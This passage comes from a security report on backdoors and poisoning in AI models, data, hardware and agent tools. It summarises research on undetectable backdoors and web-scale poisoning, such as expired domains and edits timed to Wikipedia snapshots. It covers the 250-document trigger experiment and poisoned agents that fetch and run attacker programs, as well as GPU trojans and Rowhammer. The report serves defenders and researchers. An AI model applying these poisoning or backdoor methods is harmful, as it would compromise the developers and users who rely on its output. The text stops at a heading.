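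The other result covers far fewer models but is stronger, because the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who can inspect the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability for Random Fourier Features, a simpler learning method that processes its inputs with randomly chosen functions. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Finding the backdoor would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The researchers proved something similar for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, using a different assumption.

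Neither result shows that every trojan is undetectable. The first doesn't apply to a tester who has the weights, and the second doesn't cover language models trained in the usual way. The theorem is therefore consistent with the scanners above, but it does rule out a general test that would certify any model from an untrusted supplier.

Attackers who can only poison the training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers trojans where the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of the training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

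Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The proof assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, and obtaining them is often the hardest part. It also doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' second result, or who write directly into the weights.

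Goldwasser and colleagues also considered what a client could do without detecting the backdoor:

- **Verify the training.** The client supplies the random numbers and requires a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the approach is much harder to apply if the client also relies on the company to choose the method.
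- **Add noise to each input.** Random noise can disrupt the attacker's small change. The client has to know roughly how large that change may be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can use a larger one. Enough noise to stop any change could make the model useless.
- **Train the model further.** An attacker can build the signature-based backdoor to survive this. Whether the same is true of the backdoors that stay hidden from someone inspecting the weights is an open question.

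### Have attackers used trojaned weights?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or state delivering trojaned weights to a victim. The known examples are researchers' demonstrations. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin described their model as purely educational. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, people downloaded it more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The model's page carried a warning that it was for research only and did not come from the real developer, but didn't mention the false information. Huynh, who headed the company behind the project, thought the people who downloaded the model knew about the edit and that probably nobody had used it in a working product.

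Help Net Security reports that Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use Lazarus, but this covers only that one technique. The closest real incidents each lack an essential feature. The malicious files that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face relied on code rather than on anything the model had learned. The false ransomware samples and the abuse of the chatbot Tay changed what working systems had learned, but nobody reported a hidden trigger in either.

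The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a trojaned model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, and few organisations inspect the weights they download. However, malicious packages and pickle files are easier for attackers to use and don't need a trigger. Kirkwood considered the research a good reason to prepare, but thought calling such models "sleeper agents" went further than the evidence.

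## How does poisoned data reach a model, and how much does it take?

Most of the trojans described above came from someone who ran the training or edited the finished weights. Data poisoning needs less access, because the attacker only has to put altered examples where a developer will collect them.

### Where poisoned data can enter

Developers usually train a language model in two phases. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from a very large collection, most of it from the web. Post-training then uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn the model into an assistant or agent.

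Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these copies account for 97 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Anyone who can write on one of the copied pages, even in a comment section, may get text into the training data. Developers also reuse datasets published by others, so tampering with one can affect everyone who downloads it afterwards.

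Private datasets can also be poisoned. MITRE's entry for this route, *Data*, notes that companies often hire outside services to label their examples, and that an attacker could change the labels. In the earlier retailer example, a dishonest worker at the labelling firm could mark complaints about one product as praise. The retailer also fine-tunes its model on customers' emails, so anyone could submit poisoned examples by email.

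A dataset can also carry ordinary malware, for instance if its creator saved it as a pickle file.

### Links whose contents change

LAION-400M is a dataset of 408 million captioned images, but its creators published only the captions and links to the images. Large image datasets often take this form because storing the images is expensive and publishing them can raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the images from the original websites, perhaps years later.

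In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could exploit that delay. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, the attacker can register the name and put a different image at the old link. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's creators and its later users receive different content from the same link. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose links whose captions suit the attack.

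About 0.71 per cent of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains in 2022. Not all of these domains were for sale, but the researchers estimated that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the dataset, or about 40,800 images. Even on the day another dataset, COYO-700M, came out, an attacker could have controlled 0.1 per cent of its images for less than $1,000, because its creators had spent nearly a year collecting the links.

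To test whether such a small share could affect a model, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on it. In 60 per cent of attempts, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label that the researchers intended. Attempts to make a safety filter reject a chosen image succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. These attacks needed images with particular captions, and the researchers assumed a budget of $1,000 for the domains, so the results don't show what $60 would achieve.

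The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domain. To see whether anyone still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month, and more than 800 across all the datasets during the study.

Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now include a hash of each image. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download program, that checks each image against its hash. This protects anyone who uses it from split-view poisoning, as long as the hash was computed before the attacker replaced the image. Nobody had saved LAION-400M's original image files, so its hashes can't reveal changes made before they were computed.

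Checking hashes also discards many harmless images, since a website that resizes a picture changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A developer who required matching hashes would lose 62 per cent of the images still available. That may be one reason the practice has not spread further. Three large datasets that appeared after the researchers first published their warning came without hashes.

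### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second route that Carlini and colleagues describe works even if the attacker controls a page for only a short time. Wikipedia asks developers not to copy its live pages and instead publishes complete snapshots. It makes snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers soon undo most vandalism, but if a snapshot captures a malicious edit first, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

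An edit made at a random time would probably miss the snapshot. However, Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order and at a fairly steady speed, so the researchers could usually predict when it would copy a given article to within about 30 minutes. Of the past edits that volunteers had undone, about 32 per cent had stayed up for more than an hour, which would often have been long enough for a timed edit to be included in the snapshot.

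They combined the two measurements and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of the English articles in a snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. The researchers made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia would probably have blocked anyone who tried to change so many articles. But the researchers also assumed only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again after each reversal.

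If Wikipedia waited before publishing a snapshot, it could remove edits that volunteers had since undone. The researchers calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent. They suggested that Wikipedia do this and also copy the articles in random order.

Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern training dataset, so poisoning 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's articles would poison only about 0.004 per cent of the dataset's documents.

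### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of this question up to that time, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, including its weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

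They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then random tokens. They aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They ran each combination of model, data and poison three times, which gave 72 trained models.

The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so gibberish scores much higher than ordinary prose. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while output without the trigger remained coherent.

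The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The backdoor appeared at a similar point in training, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

### Why a fixed number matters more than a percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share:

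420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

Earlier research usually described poison as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up that share.

| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
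| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, doubling the training data leaves the attacker's work unchanged and gives the developer twice as much text to check. A larger dataset also takes in more websites, which gives the attacker more places to put the documents. Larger models would be safer if the attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, because doubling the data would then double the attacker's work.

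It isn't certain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Clean text also doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counter what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

The 250-document figure applies to one kind of attack on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the largest models now in use are far bigger. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with gibberish and language switching, a model's sensitivity to poison depended on its size and on how far its training had progressed. These experiments' curves show performance on clean text rather than how often a trigger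 works, so they don't directly contradict the 250-document result. They do suggest that a single number won't describe every effect of poisoning.

### Beyond gibberish

A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance but otherwise of little use to an attacker, so Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours on a smaller scale. For one, they continued pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

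They also fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

This matters for companies that hire others to prepare their data. In one earlier study, 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative, and one contractor might well handle that many. Researchers have studied poisoning through the web more than they have studied how easily attackers could get such a job.

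Some attacks don't need a trigger, because the attacker wants the model to repeat a false claim to everyone who asks about a subject. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes a simulated attack of this kind on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. The team added false medical information that an AI system had written. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarises the experiment in a 2025 notice with the same title.

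A team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, reported that corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of a model's training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The standard tests for medical models did not reveal which models the team had poisoned. The poisoned data included an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The team also showed how an attacker could hide such an article in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see it but a program that copies pages might.

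In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001 per cent would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times the amount of poisoned text in the 250-document experiment. The medical result is a percentage, so it doesn't show whether poisoning a larger dataset would take more false articles or the same number.

The team also built a program that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, the program caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models. This figure doesn't measure how often it flagged correct advice, which a hospital would also need to know.

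### Does later training remove the effect?

Post-training follows pretraining and could weaken the effects of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found some evidence of this. The switch to German gradually became less reliable when they continued training on clean text, and their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show that an attacker could put a working backdoor into a finished assistant.

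Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could teach models false preferences, such as that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that was 0.1 per cent poison. Before post-training, the largest model favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the original effect, but the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

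An experiment with agents had the opposite result. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used three stages of clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. One trigger was a file path containing "anthropic". Such a path could appear in an ordinary request on a computer at that company, so the attacker wouldn't have to send the agent anything.

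When the trigger appeared, the largest agent could produce a command to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if it produced the command at least once. By this measure, the attack worked on 92.7 per cent of requests for the largest model, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the command without a trigger.

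The success rate looks higher partly because of the 32 tries. An agent that produced the command in 8 per cent of independent tries would score about 93 per cent. An 8 per cent rate might still satisfy a real attacker, since an agent may encounter the trigger many times and one success is enough to compromise the computer.

The attack also needed far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report that 2,500 documents made up 0.0005 per cent of their training data, so the full 0.1 per cent is about 500,000. They tested smaller amounts only with a different trigger, a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. With that trigger, the full amount of poison worked on 10.5 per cent of requests on average, while 2,500 documents worked on 1.4 per cent in a single training run. A run with 50,000 documents produced only 0.8 per cent, so these low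 figures are unreliable.

The two studies from 2026 disagree about whether larger models are easier or harder to poison, perhaps because they measured different things. A mild preference between car brands affects ordinary answers, so ordinary conversations in post-training can change it. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a hidden response to a trigger is harder to correct this way, but Souly and colleagues' results show that a trigger alone doesn't guarantee that the poison survives. When Hu and colleagues used a different style of poisoned document with the file-path trigger, the attack on their largest model worked on only 3.2 per cent of requests. Clean post-training therefore removes poison only some of the time.

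### How much do filters remove?

Developers filter the data they collect before training on it. They extract the main text from each page, remove duplicates, and discard pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or are badly written. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would survive this process if an attacker posted it in website comments.

They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them. In a simulation, they replaced real comments on the copied pages with poisoned text and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. The poisoned text survived extraction in 71.9 per cent of cases, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed all the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds:

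0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comment section, to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. That would be a lot of work for a person, but a program could post the comments automatically. The filters rejected most of the poisoned pages, but they rejected pages with their original comments almost as often, passing only 7.2 per cent of them.

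Removing duplicates made no difference because the tool compared whole documents, and two different pages with the same comment aren't duplicates. Having a language model rewrite web text before training worked better against some attacks. It removed the effect of gibberish and of instructions to repeat text, but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, because a good rewrite preserves a page's meaning, including its false claims.

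The estimate depends on Dolma 3's filters. It also relies on a simulation, because posting poison on real websites could have harmed people. Some websites would have blocked automated comments, and large AI companies may collect and filter their data differently. The same method showed that adverts are a poor way to deliver poison, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

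Filtering is harder when an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. If 250 are enough, a filter that catches 99 per cent of them forces the attacker to supply 25,000, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Filters also have to distinguish poisoned documents from ordinary ones, and the most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment read like ordinary technical writing. An attacker can also test text against publicly available filters before posting it.

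Graf and colleagues suggest paying more attention to provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from. A developer could remove comments before training or give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously. Comparing copies of the same page from different dates could also reveal suspicious additions. These measures would not stop an attacker who owned the whole website, and removing comments would discard much useful text. Website owners could help by requiring people to log in before they comment. WordPress, a common system for running websites, ran 85.2 per cent of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could affect many of them.

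### Confirmed cases

The results above come from researchers who poisoned their own training data or simulated doing so. The two confirmed incidents are the false ransomware samples and the abuse of the chatbot Tay. Neither involved a language model pretrained on poisoned web pages.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. They found one among the Conceptual Captions 3M domains with more than ten images. A company that buys up unused domain names had acquired it and was returning an advert in place of every picture. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. The LAION images were downloaded in 2022, so the search would have missed any later attack.

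Attackers already use the methods data poisoning would need. They buy expired domains to spread malware, and they run networks of automated accounts that post propaganda. Those campaigns target people and their computers, but the text they leave on public websites can enter training data even if nobody intended it.

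## Can GPUs and other hardware be the way in?

Victims load packages, datasets and models onto chips they didn't make and may never see. Tampering with a chip could affect everything that runs on it, but there is less public evidence for this route than for any other. MITRE rates Hardware as only Feasible, below every other route.

A GPU server has several layers, usually from different companies, but MITRE's two-sentence entry treats hardware as a single route.

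| Layer | Who could tamper with it | What the change could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | The designer, a supplier of ready-made circuit designs, the factory | Any calculation the chip performs |
| Board and firmware | The board's maker, the supplier of its firmware | How the device starts and which settings it uses |
| Management controller | The server's maker, the supplier of the controller's firmware | The whole server, even when its main system is off |
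| Drivers and container software | Anyone who gets into the developer's release pipeline | The operating system and the containers that use the GPU |
| Resale and transit | Distributors, resellers, carriers | Any part they can open, replace or reprogram |

Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device. The management controller is a small, separate computer inside a server. Administrators use it to restart or update the server remotely.

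Many people can handle a chip before it reaches a data centre. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained to a US Senate committee in December 2026 how smugglers get hold of the company's chips. He said NVIDIA sells them to computer makers, who combine them with other companies' parts and sell the finished machines on. In 2025 investigators in Texas broke up a smuggling ring that had allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels on shipments with those of a fake company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Neither report mentions altered chips, but anyone who can relabel a shipment also has the chance to open it.

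### A trojan built into an accelerator

A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a chip's circuits. Attacking a neural network this way is difficult because the chip's makers don't usually know which model a customer will run, and the model may not exist yet. Many earlier designs assumed that the attacker knew the model. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) presents a trojan that does nothing until the attacker programs it for a particular model.

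They altered a commercial Xilinx accelerator design that runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The accelerator is too small to hold a whole model, so it receives the weights in portions. The added circuit detected certain portions and replaced them with the attacker's weights just before the calculation.

The target was a model that recognises traffic signs. With 30 weights swapped, the accelerator classified a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when a trigger pattern covered 6.25 per cent of the picture. The attack worked on 78 per cent of such pictures, and on about 83 per cent when more weights were swapped. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at around 94 per cent, the same as on an untampered accelerator. The trojan added less than 1 per cent to the circuit and did not slow it down.

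The model file never changed, so its hash and signature would still match. A scanner that looks for trojans in the weights would also find nothing, because the altered weights existed only inside the accelerator.

An attacker would need access twice, though, first to plant the circuit during design or manufacture, and later to reach a device in use, copy its model, work out the replacement weights and load them. Warnecke and colleagues think this is within reach of states and multinational corporations. The two-step process could also suit them, since they could put the trojan in every car of a given type and activate it only in a few.

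The experiment was easier than a real attack on a GPU would be. The researchers loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA, whereas a chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden channel for loading them. The researchers argue that the attack would also work on fixed chips such as Google's TPU, an accelerator with a similar structure, but they didn't build one.

Finding such a trojan would be hard. The usual method is to compare a suspect chip with a clean one, but no clean one exists if the designer or a supplier added the trojan. An investigator could photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct its circuit, but would still have to recognise a few malicious parts in an unfamiliar design. This is too expensive to do for more than a handful of chips.

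An easier check is to run the same model in ordinary software and compare its answers with the accelerator's. The answers should differ only when the trigger is present, so a test on clean pictures would miss the trojan. Continuously checking real inputs would catch more but lose much of the accelerator's benefit.

### Flaws in server firmware and container software

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a hardware trojan in an AI chip. The documented weaknesses in AI servers are mistakes by their manufacturers, and none proves that anyone tampered with a product before delivery.

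Management controllers are a good example, because many server brands buy the firmware for them from the same few suppliers. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, firmware from the supplier AMI (CVE-2024-54085). The flaw let anyone who could reach the controller over the network skip the login and take control of the server. AMI issued a fix, but each server maker had to adapt it for its own machines. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers had exploited.

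Flaws in Supermicro's controllers were closer to a supply-chain problem. The security company Binarly reported in September 2025 that an attacker with administrator access could get the controller to accept altered firmware as genuine. Such firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system. A dishonest reseller, or the previous customer of a rented server, could in principle leave it for the next user. The remedies are to install the maker's updates and keep the controllers on a separate network that outsiders can't reach.

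The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers, which are meant to keep programs apart, access to a GPU. In September 2024, researchers at Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container image take control of the server running it (CVE-2024-0132). NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the company issued another in February 2025. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a second serious flaw with a similar effect (CVE-2025-23266). On a server shared by several customers, one customer's image could have exposed the models and data of all the others. Updated versions of the toolkit fix both flaws.

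The toolkit flaws would have made a tampered image much more damaging, because the attacker's code could have reached everything on the machine instead of only what the operator had given that container.

### One flipped bit

A GPU can also corrupt a model without any fault in its software. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and repeatedly reading one row of memory can disturb the rows next to it, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Security researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it in an NVIDIA GPU.

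They tested three cards and flipped eight bits in one of them, the RTX A6000. They then used individual flips to damage five image-recognition models. One flipped bit cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26 to 0.08 per cent. The test has 1,000 categories, so guessing at random would score about 0.1 per cent.

A single bit can do this because each weight in the test was a 16-bit number, and a few of those bits set its scale. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That one huge number then swamps the rest of the calculation. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. The researchers tried four of their eight flips on the models, and the two in less important bits changed accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

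The attack worked only if the attacker could run programs on the same GPU as the victim, as can happen when a cloud company shares one card between customers, and if error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single wrong bit. The other two cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080, showed no flips. An owner would also soon notice the damage, because the model would get nearly everything wrong.

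NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. On the A6000, ECC took up about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent.

That advice is no longer enough. In August 2026 the Toronto team published a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the first study. Some flips were so close together that ECC could not repair them. With ECC on, the card had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until somebody reset it. The researchers also gave an ordinary user's program full control of the host computer.

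The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this takeover works on all four tested cards with ECC enabled. The paper supports that only for the A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud service where the researchers could not enable ECC.

NVIDIA now recommends that owners turn on ECC and the IOMMU, a feature that limits which parts of a computer's memory a device can reach. It also recommends monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. The researchers add that customers who don't trust each other shouldn't share a GPU. According to The Next Web, they believe a complete fix requires new memory hardware. OSG (2026), which runs shared computing for researchers, notes that the problem has no CVE number. Vulnerability scanners generally search by that number, so a routine scan may not flag an exposed card.

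So far the researchers have found no bit flips in HBM, the memory in NVIDIA's largest data-centre GPUs. This is only partly reassuring, because HBM's built-in error correction could hide single flips.

Both attacks could follow from a tampered package, though neither involves a tampered GPU. The attacker in *GPUThor* only needs to run an ordinary program on the GPU, which a malicious library inside a training job can do. An attacker who started with few permissions could then take control of the whole server.

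### What a GPU can prove about itself

Device attestation lets a customer check a GPU from a distance. The device sends a signed statement about its identity and its firmware, and the customer's software, called the verifier, decides whether to trust it. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported this since the H100. The process has five steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each GPU its own secret key, which is meant never to leave the chip, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
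2. Each time the GPU starts, it computes hashes of its firmware and records certain security settings. These records are called measurements.
3. The verifier sends the GPU a random number.
4. The GPU signs the measurements and the random number with its secret key, and returns them with its certificate.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, makes sure that the manufacturer has not revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with the values the manufacturer has published for approved firmware.

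The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. If every check succeeds, the answer is fresh, it came from something holding a genuine GPU's key, and it describes a firmware version the manufacturer approved.

This is useful against tampering in transit. A counterfeit card has no valid key, and altered or outdated firmware produces the wrong hashes. The customer then knows not to send the GPU any models or data.

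Attestation is much weaker against tampering at the factory. A trojan in the circuits doesn't change the firmware, so the hashes still match, and the chip can sign an accurate statement while calculating with the attacker's weights. If the manufacturer itself put malicious code in the firmware, the published values would reflect that code. A factory employee who copied the secret keys could make another device answer as the real GPU. An attacker who altered the measuring component could make it report the values the verifier expects.

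Attestation also covers only what the device measures. A GPU's attestation doesn't describe the server's management controller, which needs its own checks, or reveal a bit that flips in memory after the GPU has started. However, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, the main use of GPU attestation, gives a whole GPU to one customer at a time. *GPUHammer* says that this rules out its attack on another customer's model.

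### The dispute over backdoors in AI chips

A check that depends on the manufacturer's keys and published values can't establish whether the manufacturer itself tampered with the hardware. That was the difficulty in 2025, when China's government asked whether NVIDIA had built backdoors into its chips.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator asked NVIDIA for an explanation and, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), for supporting documents.

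Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the two reasons the regulator gave. US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. Both would justify asking questions, but neither a proposed law nor the ability to build such functions shows that NVIDIA put them in the H20. The regulator named no suspicious circuit, firmware or network traffic in an H20, and does not seem to have published any technical findings since.

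NVIDIA denied the charge within days. Its statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argues that such features would be a mistake, because hackers could find and use any secret control. Its example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. This is a good argument against adding backdoors, but it is not evidence that none exist. NVIDIA stood to lose sales in China, and its statement cites no outside inspection of the H20.

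The US government has the same worry about Chinese chips. A law passed in December 2022 will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain semiconductors from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* explains that Congress feared "hardware backdoors, malicious firmware, and malicious software", and that officials proposed detailed rules in February 2026. Like the Chinese summons, the law is based on what a manufacturer under a rival government could do. Trojans are so hard to find in a finished chip that a government may see avoiding the supplier as its only practical protection.

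The tracking proposal that worried the Chinese regulator is the Chip Security Act, which members of both US parties introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling. The original text would have given the government 180 days to require "location verification" in advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

One way to check a chip's location uses a signed reply like the one in attestation. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because light couldn't make a longer round trip in that time. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive early. The method gives only a rough location and fails if someone copies the chip's key to a computer near the server.

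Supporters say this is nothing like a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, claims that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the law as *requiring* a mechanism that limits a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and does not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

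The supporters are right that a timed reply can't turn a chip off. The remaining disagreement is about trust in later firmware updates. A company that signs its chips' firmware can add functions in an update, so a foreign buyer has to trust both the company and the government that regulates it. But this was already true of the H20, with or without a location law.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that an industry group that includes NVIDIA also called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. A House committee still approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and by November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill. The White House had not endorsed it at that point, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*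 (2026).

According to Eastland's unnamed sources, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the measure in the final defence bill, which both houses still had to pass. This version of the measure would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it may not require changes to the chips. A few days earlier, NVIDIA had announced that companies outside the US that rent out its AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' locations for US government audits.

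## How do agent tools and skills become a way in?

Unlike hardware trojans, malicious agent tools have already been used in real attacks, to steal emails and spread credential-stealing malware. They are easy to publish and can use whatever access a user has given the agent.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act for it. When the retailer's assistant has to find an order, the model writes a request that names a tool and gives the order number. The agent program runs the tool and passes the result back to the model as more text.

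The Model Context Protocol standardises this exchange. A developer offers tools through an MCP server, a program that the agent connects to. The server sends the agent a list of its tools, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool that suits the task. The server carries out the call, using any password or access token the user has given it. Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer and others on a remote machine that someone else controls.

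A skill is simpler. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a folder with a text file of instructions, SKILL.md, and any scripts the author adds. The user installs it by copying the folder to where the agent looks for skills. The agent then follows the instructions and runs the scripts in its own session, with the files, network connection and credentials it already has.

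### Hidden code and hidden instructions

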